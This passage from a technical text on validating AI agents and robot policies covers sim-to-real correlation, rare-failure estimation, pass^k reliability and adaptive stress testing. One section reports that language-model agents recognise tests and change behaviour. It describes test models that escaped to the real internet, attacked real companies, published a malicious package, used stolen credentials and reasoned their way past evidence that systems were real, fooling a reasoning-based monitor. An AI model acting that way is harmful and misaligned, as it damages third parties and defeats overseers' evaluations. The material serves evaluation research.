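The policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in the real attempts, and the correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.90. The simulator therefore worked for choosing the best policy, but it would have been a poor guide to whether a policy met an absolute pass mark. With a mark of 50%, GR00T N1.7 would have passed in simulation, although it succeeded in only a quarter of the real attempts. The gap arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place.

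Simulated success rates are not always an upper bound on real ones, though Hickok's advice to treat them that way may be right for this simulator. In *DREAM* (2026), which compared three kinds of policy on two tasks, simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success in all but one case. *GSWorld* (2025) reports simulated rates 6 to 20 points too low for two policies on four tasks.

Correlation can also be high when simulated success rates are far from the real ones. In a dish-stacking task from *SimFoundry* (2026), two policies succeeded every time on the real robot but only 34% and 64% of the time in simulation. A third succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and never in simulation. The correlation is still 0.88, because the usual (Pearson) correlation measures how close the points lie to some straight line, not to the line where simulated and real rates are equal. With only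 three policies, a high correlation can also easily occur by chance.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds two measures. Spearman's correlation looks only at the order. If d is the difference between a policy's places in the simulated and real rankings of n policies, and there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

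The other measure, the **mean maximum rank violation**, reflects how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these gaps over all policies.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports results that show the difference. Of five models, HyVLA ranked first in the RoboTwin simulator but fourth on a real robot, and the three models that beat it had each ranked one place lower in the simulator than on the robot. The squared rank differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 72/120, or 0.40. Although that is low, a buyer who trusted the simulator would have lost only 13 percentage points in real success rate, because the best model succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts and HyVLA in 20. The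 mean maximum rank violation is 8 percentage points.

The correlation rose to 0.97 after the researchers repaired faults in how the simulator handled contact between objects. The repair may well have improved the simulator, but the figures are weak evidence about the ranking. The top four models had between 20 and 24 real successes in 30 attempts, and each count has a standard error of about 2.4, so repeating the real trials could easily have changed the order.

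Simulation and real trials can disagree about which of two policies is better. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) compared two policies on five tasks. Real trials identified a winner with confidence on only two, and simulation agreed with the real result on one of those and disagreed on the other. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in 8 of 9 comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the real success rates were close, at 40% and 35%, but the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, so a wide lead in simulation does not guarantee that a policy is better in reality.

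Results for other simulators range widely. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physics program with a neural network trained to imitate the world, and got a rank correlation of 0.97 with a public leaderboard of real trials across eight policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested five policies in an established simulator and found a Kendall's τ of 0.60, which means that 8 of the 10 pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. One explanation is that the differences between simulation and reality hurt some policies more than others, as experiments in *AutoEval* (2025) showed. A simulator that ranked earlier policies correctly may therefore misjudge a new one that relies on something the simulator gets wrong.

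### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator is wrong by a steady amount, a few real trials can reveal the error and validators can subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called **prediction-powered inference**. They run the policy in a large number of simulated cases and also run a small number of cases both in simulation and in reality. Then

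estimate = average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

The robot-arm figures can illustrate this method, although Hickok did not use it. GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 scored 83% over the full simulated benchmark of 916 episodes. In the 45 pairs, it scored 20 points lower in reality than in simulation. Subtracting that gap from 83% gives a corrected estimate of about 63%. For Galaxea 0.5 alone, the corrected estimate is 61% minus 13 points, or about 48%.

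The correction is fair only if the pairs are a random sample of the simulated cases. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same method, picks them uniformly at random for this reason. Hickok had to use the 40 objects still available, so the 63% might not hold for the others.

It also isn't obvious that the simulated runs help at all, since the 45 real trials already give an estimate of 64% by themselves. With very many simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between real and simulated results in the pairs. Suppose real and simulated results both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ. The variance of the difference is

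σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is smaller than σ², the variance of the real results alone, only if ρ is above one half. If ρ is below one half, the validator would do better to ignore the simulator.

The experiments fit this pattern. Badithela and colleagues had a robot pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and repeatedly drew 60 of them as pairs. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval for its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimated that getting the same precision without simulation would have taken over 25% more hardware trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the estimated saving was just over 20%. When they restricted that policy to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation did not help.

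Savings of a fifth or a quarter are useful but modest, given the work that went into the simulator. The team scanned the room, calibrated the cameras, used the same random seeds in both settings, and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. The method also does not help with very rare failures. If an agent fails once in a million runs, 60 real trials will almost certainly contain no failures, so the correction cannot show whether the simulator reproduces them accurately.

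### Testing a policy in worlds it was not planned for

Even a well-checked simulator has parameters whose values nobody knows exactly. **Robustness analysis** measures how much errors in these values affect the policy's performance. The validator optimises the policy for one value of a parameter, freezes the policy, and runs it in a series of evaluation models that differ only in that parameter. This produces a curve of, for example, collision probability against the parameter's value in the evaluation model.

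*Policy Validation* takes a policy for the toy collision problem that was optimised for an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and tests it at limits from 0 to 2 m/s². Part of the outcome follows from how long the aircraft needs, if the random kicks are ignored, to open a 50-metre gap from level flight.

| True acceleration limit (m/s²) | Time needed to open a 50-metre gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 seconds |
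| 1 (the planned value) | 13 seconds |
| 0.5 | 15 seconds |
| 0.25 | 20 seconds |
| 0 | never |

Doubling the limit saves little more than a second, because the aircraft already spends most of the time at its full climb or descent rate. Cutting it to a quarter adds more than seven seconds. This helps explain the lopsided results mentioned earlier for limits of 1.25 and 0.25. With a limit of zero, the advisories have no effect, so the collision rate is the same as with no system.

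At a limit of 0.25, some collisions are unavoidable whatever the policy, so a rising collision rate does not by itself show that the policy is fragile. To find out how much of the rise is due to the policy, the validator can optimise a second policy for 0.25 and test it at that limit. If the second policy has almost as many collisions, the environment has become harder and a better policy won't help much. If it has far fewer, the original policy depends on an assumption that may be false, and the designers may need to retrain it for robustness.

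Tests should cover the range of values that is plausible in operation. If every aircraft in the fleet falls between 0.8 and 1.2, problems at 0.25 hardly matter for deployment, although *Policy Validation* notes that extreme cases can still help designers. Testing one parameter at a time can miss problems caused by combinations, such as a sluggish aircraft with a slow pilot. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten parameters with five values each give almost ten million evaluation models.

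Economists face the same problem when they use simulated economies to design policies such as taxes. Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, optimised policies in a simulated economy with households, firms, a central bank and a government. Small changes to the model made the policies noticeably less effective. Training against deliberately unfavourable changes made the policies more robust, even to kinds of change not used in training. The changed economies were also simulated, so the study measures how sensitive a policy is to the model, not how well it would work in a real economy. Even so, a policy that fails when its own simulator changes slightly is risky for a country to adopt.

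### Agents that recognise a test

The ACAS X table gives the same advisory for the same inputs whether they come from a simulator or an aircraft. Language-model agents can behave differently when something in their surroundings suggests they are being tested, as Fable 5.2 did when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. For these agents, an accurate simulation of files, websites and users is not enough if the agent can recognize it as a simulation.

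Recent models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and computer tasks as coming from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

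These figures probably overstate how often a model recognises a test in the middle of a task, because the researchers asked the question outright. They could also understate it if a model concealed that it had recognised a test. The examples of real use came from public collections, which may differ from a company's private traffic. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test. They recommend that developers publish how recognisable each test is along with its results.

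Fable 5.2 cheated less when it had reason to suspect it was being tested. An agent that suspects a test may instead behave worse, because it reasons that nothing in a simulation can be harmed. If it is wrong about being in a simulation, it could cause real harm.

### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents this search found, and in September Anthropic added a fourth and a longer assessment.

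All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. The machines were in fact online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install software that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's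 database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's system, but stopped when it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed. It then broke into an outside party's machine.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. It had changed its mind by September, after investigators replayed the runs from chosen points with edited evidence. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the history of the run, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded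 that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. These are a developer's findings about its own models, and the evaluation organisation METR has agreed to investigate independently.

In replays of the original situation, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years lowered this only to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. A plain statement of what was out of bounds would probably have prevented the attack.

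Anthropic's earlier tests had not predicted any of this. None had combined conflicting signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, in every harmful run, the model's written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

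Telling an agent that nothing in a test is real changes what the test measures. Such a test may be adequate for measuring whether a model *can* break into a system, but it is a poor measure of whether the model would refrain from doing so, because the prompt has removed the main reason to refrain.

Telling the model in the prompt that it had no internet access also did not disconnect it. Anthropic's list of missed precautions includes checking every route to the internet before the test and watching the logs while it runs. Monitors also need testing. One that Anthropic tried afterwards on the Mythos 5 run flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the investigators gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

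However, a sealed test environment can't fully reproduce the conditions an agent will meet on the open internet, and a poor copy is easier for the agent to recognise as a test. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of when the realism of a live connection is worth the risk.

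## Estimating how often the agent fails

Once validators have a test environment they trust, the simplest way to estimate a failure probability is **direct sampling**, which means running the agent many times and counting the failures. In the toy collision problem, the optimal policy had 3 collisions in 10,000 runs, which gives an estimate of 0.0003. Another 10,000 runs could easily contain one collision or five, so validators also need to state how far off the estimate might be.

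### Three collisions in 10,000 runs

The **standard error** measures how much an estimate typically varies from one batch of runs to the next. For a failure probability p estimated from n independent runs, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the toy problem this comes to 0.00017, which is 58% of the estimate. This ratio, the relative standard error, is roughly 1/√k when there are k failures, so precision depends on the number of failures and very little on the total number of runs. Getting the ratio down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means some 330,000 runs at this collision rate and 100 million for an agent that fails once in a million runs. Common events need far fewer runs. In *Policy Validation*, the estimated rate of advisories stabilizes long before the estimated rate of collisions.

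The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −0.00004 to 0.00064. A probability can't be negative, but this error is harmless because readers will treat the lower end as zero. The upper end matters more, and it is too low. If the true probability were 0.00064, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing three or fewer collisions in 10,000 runs, so somewhat higher values are also compatible with the result. The formula fails because it assumes the count follows a symmetrical bell curve, but a count that averages about three can rise much further above its average than it can fall below it.

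An exact interval uses the binomial distribution of the count instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the probability at which three or fewer collisions would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the probability at which three or more would have that chance. The interval runs from about 0.00006 to 0.0009. The top is fourteen times the bottom, so three collisions give only a rough estimate. A Bayesian analyst who starts by treating every probability as equally likely gets a similar range, 0.0001 to 0.0009.

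### When no run fails

If there are no failures at all, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from zero to zero, as if the agent were perfect. The exact method still works. An agent with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

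The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. A thousand clean runs bound the failure probability at 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that fails once in two million runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing three million without a failure. The team can instead allow one failure in 4.74 million runs, which gives the same 95% confidence and raises that agent's chance of passing to 31%. But the team has to choose between the two rules in advance. If it runs three million, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4.74 million, it has a 7.6% chance, instead of 5%, of accepting an agent that fails exactly once in a million runs.

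The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a team gets its three million runs by replaying 3,000 recorded encounters 1,000 times each with different sensor noise. If the encounter largely determines whether the aircraft collide, the team has little more than 3,000 independent cases, and the bound is closer to one in a thousand than one in a million.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

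*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research institute RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

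This is the most favourable case, because real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance needed to measure the rate to within 20%, which takes 96 events, and the distance needed to show that a car is better than human drivers. For the latter, let H be the human rate and λ the car's true rate. An 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence takes

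n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

miles. The difference is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are extremely expensive to demonstrate.

| What the miles would show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
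| The car is better than this, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For a car with a death rate only 5% below the human one, the last requirement rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

The time needed to drive the 275 million miles depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks. But testing 10,000 cars on public roads more or less amounts to deploying them. The required distances are, if anything, too short. They are based on the assumption that deaths are separate events, although one crash can kill several people. They also depend on the fatality rate for human drivers being known exactly and staying constant, when it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 in two decades. It is also unclear whether miles driven before a major software update still count.

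Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation. Crashes and injuries are frequent enough to measure on the road, but a low crash rate shows that the death rate is low only if the two rates rise and fall together.

### Making failures more common and correcting for it

In a simulator, unlike on a road, validators can make dangerous situations more common than they are in operation and then correct the estimate. This is **importance sampling**. They draw trajectories from a substitute distribution P′, called the proposal, instead of the real distribution P. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by P′ in the formula for the average of a metric:

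f(π) = Σ f_traj(τ) × P(τ) = Σ f_traj(τ) × [P(τ) / P′(τ)] × P′(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories drawn from P′, with each result multiplied by a weight w(τ) = P(τ) / P′(τ). Validators can therefore estimate it from n simulated runs as

f(π) ≈ (1/n) × Σ f_traj(τᵢ) × w(τᵢ)

If only the distribution of starting states changes, the transition probabilities cancel, and a run's weight is the real probability of its starting state divided by that state's probability under the proposal distribution.

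Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, 5% of those end in a collision, and the rest never do. The collision probability is then 0.0005. Direct sampling of 10,000 encounters would include about 100 difficult ones and 5 collisions, for a relative standard error of 45%. If the proposal distribution makes half the encounters difficult, the same number of encounters will include about 250 collisions, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The weighted total is still about 5, which gives the same estimate of 0.0005, but the relative standard error falls to 6%. Direct sampling would need about fifty times as many encounters to reach that standard error.

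*Policy Validation* applies importance sampling to the toy problem, starting 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. A coarse dynamic programming calculation gives the collision probability from each combination of altitude and vertical rate, and the proposal distribution draws starting states in proportion to that probability. In 50,000 runs, importance sampling produced 939 collisions and direct sampling produced 246. Both methods ended at the same estimate, but importance sampling was already close to it after 10,000 runs. The gain is modest because the proposal changed only the starting states. Making unfavourable random disturbances more likely as well would have produced more collisions.

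The ideal proposal draws each trajectory with probability proportional to |f_traj(τ)| × P(τ). When the metric is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this proposal draws only failures, in proportion to their probability under P. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to calculate it. Building this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, but it is still the ideal that practical proposals should approximate.

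It also shows that P′ must give a positive probability to every trajectory that contributes to the metric, meaning every τ for which f_traj(τ) × P(τ) is not zero. P′ may leave out harmless trajectories, because they add nothing to the sum. A footnote in the textbook gives a stricter condition, that P′ must cover everything that can happen under P, but the ideal proposal does not meet it.

### Learning where the failures are

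Designing a proposal by hand requires a good idea of how the agent fails. The **cross-entropy method** learns one from simulations instead. As Corso and colleagues describe it, validators choose a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and start with one close to the real distribution. They simulate a batch of runs, keep the failures, and weight each one by P/P′. They then fit a new distribution from the family to the weighted failures and draw the next batch from it. Each fit brings the distribution as close to the ideal proposal as the family allows.

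If failures are rare, the first batch will often contain none. The estimated failure probability is then zero, and there are no failures to fit the curve to. Validators therefore usually start with a looser definition of failure. They fit the curve to the worst runs in the batch, typically the worst 1% to 20%, and tighten the definition with each batch until it matches the real one.

Suppose an aircraft fails whenever a gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens once in about 32,000 runs. In the first batch, the worst tenth of the runs have gusts above 1.3, averaging about 1.75, so the second batch is centred on 1.75. In that batch, the worst tenth exceed 3.0 and have a weighted average of 3.3, so the third batch is centred on 3.3. A quarter of its runs exceed 4, so the validators can now use the real definition of failure and centre the fourth batch on 4.2. More than half the runs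 in that batch fail, and the validators use the weights to convert those failures into an estimate of the true rate. Direct sampling with 10,000 runs would most likely have found no failures.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the proposal concentrates on one kind of failure and neglects another. For example, a collision might happen because the intruder turns suddenly, with probability 0.0001, or because the pilot responds too slowly, with probability 0.0002. A proposal tuned to sudden turns might raise the first probability to 0.1 and lower the second to 0.00001. In 10,000 runs, there would be about 1,000 collisions from sudden turns and, nine times out of ten, none from slow responses. The estimate would then be about 0.0001, a third of the true value, with an apparent relative error of only 3%. In most of the remaining cases, there would be one slow-response collision, with a weight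 of 20, which would raise the estimate to about 0.0021, seven times the true value.

The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the correct value over many repetitions. But most teams would run it once and get an estimate that looked precise but was too low. A single bell curve is especially prone to this error because it can't cover two distant groups of failures well. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the real distribution keeps every weight at 10 or below, which limits overestimates, but in this example it would usually still miss the slow pilots. It helps to search for different kinds of failure first and make sure the proposal covers each one.

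**Multilevel splitting** estimates the probability of a rare failure without fitting a curve, by breaking the failure into a series of more likely steps. The steps might be passing within 500 metres, then within 300 given that the gap was under 500, and so on until a collision. Six steps with a probability of 10% each give a failure probability of one in a million. The validators estimate each step's probability by making small random changes to runs that got through the previous step. Corso and colleagues note that this method handles large numbers of variables better than the cross-entropy method. It works less well for failures that happen without a near miss first.

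The proposal distribution can also adapt during a run. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an opponent that chooses each disturbance. Their program estimates the probability of failure from each state and makes a disturbance more likely the more it raises that probability, while tracking the importance weights. They tested it on an agent that had to cross a small grid with a moving patch of lava and failed in about 0.4% of episodes. The estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, against 19,306 for direct sampling. However, a 0.4% failure rate is not very rare. The method also requires the tester to control the environment's random choices and know their real probabilities, which is rarely possible with a live website or a human user.

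### Errors that add up

An agent can be much more likely to fail over a whole run than at any one step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The same formula applies to repeated independent runs. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding on eight in a row, and would need a 99.4% success rate to raise that chance to 95%.

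In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) looked for this effect in a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases from order to payment. They built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases. The agent took the most common next step for its situation, but handed the decision to a person if the situation was rare, if large sums were at stake, or if the next step varied too much in the records. They measured this variation by entropy and set the limit at 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely options.

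The most common step's share of past cases was a good predictor of the agent's accuracy on the remaining cases. At this limit, the predicted accuracy was 67.5% and the actual accuracy was 63.7%. Across all the limits tested, the two differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Results for whole cases were much worse. The agent handled 42.3% of cases without calling on a person, but only 16.1% of all cases finished with neither a handover nor an error.

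Pal and Bhattacharya multiplied the step probabilities to predict how many cases would finish without an error by the agent when people took the decisions it handed over. The prediction was 40.4%, which was too low; the actual figure was 49.6%. Steps within a case are not independent. Once a purchase is on a routine path, the next steps tend to be routine too, so successes cluster in the same cases.

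These percentages do not predict how often a language-model agent would fail. The simulated agent was a table of frequencies, and a step counted as correct only if it matched what the company had done, so a sensible alternative counted as an error. After each error, the test continued from the recorded next step, so it did not measure whether an agent would recover from its mistake or make it worse.

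### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test language-model agents now often run each task several times and report two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, with one set of surrounding software, scored 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3.

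Agents with the same average success rate can differ in pass^8, the probability of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at every task has a pass^8 of 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. The first agent may fail at any task, whereas the second fails only at particular tasks, which its users can learn to work around.

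Real agents fall in between, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found by running 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of attempts. If every attempt at every task independently had that chance of success, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for about one task in 50,000. Its estimated pass^20 was 46.89%, so most of its failures came from tasks it failed repeatedly. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%.

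These pass^20 figures are probably too high. The estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still scores 36%. This method gives 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. An unbiased estimate of pass^k, given c successes in n runs, is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs.

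Evaluators can count the tasks an agent solves at least once or the tasks it solves every time, and the better choice depends on whether someone can check the results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but Astra solved 15 tasks all five times, compared with only 9 for Opus 5.5. A user who can test several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5, while a user who gets one attempt might prefer Astra. If the agent sends money or deletes files, a later success won't make up for an earlier failure.

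An agent with consistent results can still vary in other ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether repeated runs succeed or fail alike, whether they take similar actions in a similar order, and whether they cost about the same. An auditor who has to approve a procedure may care more about a consistent sequence of actions than about a few percentage points of success rate.

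Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less information about overall performance than the same number of runs on different tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.28% of its 10,140 runs on the business tasks. Treating those runs as independent would give a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way. *One Success Isn't Reliability* resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 results together, and got an interval of 43.12% to 49.44%, more than three times as wide. If each task has m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Here that factor is about 10.6, so the 10,140 runs give as much information about the average as about 960 independent runs. To narrow the interval, the team should add tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

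### Deciding which of two agents is better

The measured difference between two agents includes the uncertainty in both success rates. If two policies have success rates p and q in n independent trials each, the standard error of the difference is √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n). In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had two robot policies each try 100 times to put a carrot on a plate. One succeeded 68 times and the other 76. The difference of 8 percentage points is 1.3 standard errors, so luck could easily explain it. They estimate that if those were the true rates, a team should plan for about 500 trials of each policy to detect the difference, roughly ten times what is normal in robotics.

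Larger differences take far fewer trials to detect. In a towel-folding task, a fully trained policy succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, and an early version of it in 56%. About 20 trials of each would have been enough to detect that difference. But checking the results after every few trials and stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing leads to false discoveries with an ordinary statistical test, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to appear significant. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the probability of declaring a difference where none exists to about 14%.

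Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Snyder and colleagues fix the maximum number of trials and the acceptable chance of a false discovery, then spread that chance over all the possible stopping points. Before the first trial, their program calculates which combinations of successes would justify stopping at each point. In the towel task, the test stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each policy, depending on the maximum. In the carrot task, it correctly did not identify a better policy.

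*Beyond Binary Success* uses a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the test multiplies the score by 1 + ξ × (new − old), where "new" and "old" are the two policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before the results are known. The tester stops and concludes that the new policy is better if the score reaches 20. If the new policy is in fact no better, the score does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such pairs are enough if the old policy never does better than the new one.

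The method accepts partial credit, which is often more informative than a pass-or-fail result. On five simulated robot tasks it needed 598 runs in total, compared with 1,280 for the earlier method using pass-or-fail results and 2,000 for a fixed plan. On hardware it needed 286 runs, compared with 376 and 500. But with partial credit, a policy that usually completes most of a task can score higher than one that finishes more often, even though a buyer may only care about finished tasks.

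The 5% is the chance of declaring a winner when the new policy is no better. *Beyond Binary Success* misstates it in its main theorem as the chance that a declared winner is no better, which can be much higher. If only one new policy in ten is a real improvement, and the test detects 80% of those, 36% of the declared winners will not be improvements.

Both sequential methods assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If a team tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in daylight or a slipped camera may cause the difference in results. Alternating the policies in random order mostly prevents this.

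Running both agents on the same cases makes their results correlated, which can make the comparison more precise. Suppose two tunings of a collision avoidance system are tested on the same 10,000 encounters. The first collides in 200 and the second in 170, including 160 in which both collide. If the encounters had been separate samples, the difference of 30 would be about 1.6 standard errors. Because the encounters are the same, the shared collisions can be set aside, as they don't help show which tuning is better. In the 50 encounters where the outcomes differ, the first tuning collides in 40 and the second in 10, a split that is 4.2 standard errors from even.

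*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired tests to repeated runs of the same computer tasks to find which tasks became more or less reliable after a change. An overall pass^k might not show this, since it might stay the same after an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others.

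## Searching for failures and proving that some cannot happen

A failure rate alone gives engineers little help in fixing an agent because it doesn't describe how the agent fails. They can also search for a run that breaks a requirement, which is called **falsification**, and a single such run is enough. Finding the most likely failure also requires a model of how probable each run is. Proving that no failure exists requires an argument that covers every possible run, including those nobody has simulated.

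The hand-written rule for the toy collision problem has a failure that is easy to find. Suppose the aircraft starts 200 metres below the intruder, 40 seconds out, and climbs at 5 metres per second. It is heading straight for the intruder, but the rule ignores vertical rate and gives no command until the gap is under 50 metres, with nine seconds left. The rule then commands a descent, but the aircraft is still only 36 metres below the intruder when they meet. The collision happens without any random kicks, so this run is the most likely one from that start.

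Each kick halves the probability of the run, so the most likely failure has the fewest kicks. From level flight at the intruder's altitude, a collision takes at least three kicks. Three upward kicks in a row are enough if they begin when the advisory switches off, with 16 seconds left. The aircraft stops sinking, drifts slowly back up and passes 49 metres below the intruder. This run is an eighth as likely as the run with no kicks, and it exposes a weakness in the rule, which withdraws the advisory as soon as the gap reaches 50 metres.

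### Turning the environment into an adversary

**Adaptive stress testing** automates this kind of search. The agent's policy stays fixed, and an optimiser takes over the environment. At each step, this adversary chooses what happens next from everything the model allows. In *Policy Validation*, its reward for each step is

R′(s, s′) = −R(s, a) + λ × log T(s′ | s, a)

Here a is the action the agent's policy takes in state s, s′ is the next state the adversary picks, R is the agent's own reward, and T is the probability of s′ under the model. The first term rewards the adversary for lowering the agent's reward, and the second penalizes it for picking improbable next states. The logarithms of T over a run add up to the logarithm of the run's probability, so a larger λ pushes the adversary towards more probable runs.

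In the toy problem, the agent's penalty is 1.03 for the three-kick collision (one collision and three changes of advisory) and 0.02 for the run with no kicks. Compared with the harmless run, the collision raises the adversary's score by 1.01 and lowers it by λ × 3 × log 2, or about 2.08λ. The adversary therefore chooses the collision if λ is below about 0.49 and the harmless run if λ is higher. If λ is zero, even the most far-fetched disturbances don't lower its score.

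Testers who want the most likely failure can avoid choosing λ. They set the adversary's reward at each step to log T alone and impose an infinite penalty if the run ends without a failure. An infinite penalty doesn't indicate whether the search is getting closer to a failure, so many searches use one that grows with the miss distance instead. This penalty must still be large enough that a probable near miss never earns more total reward than an improbable collision.

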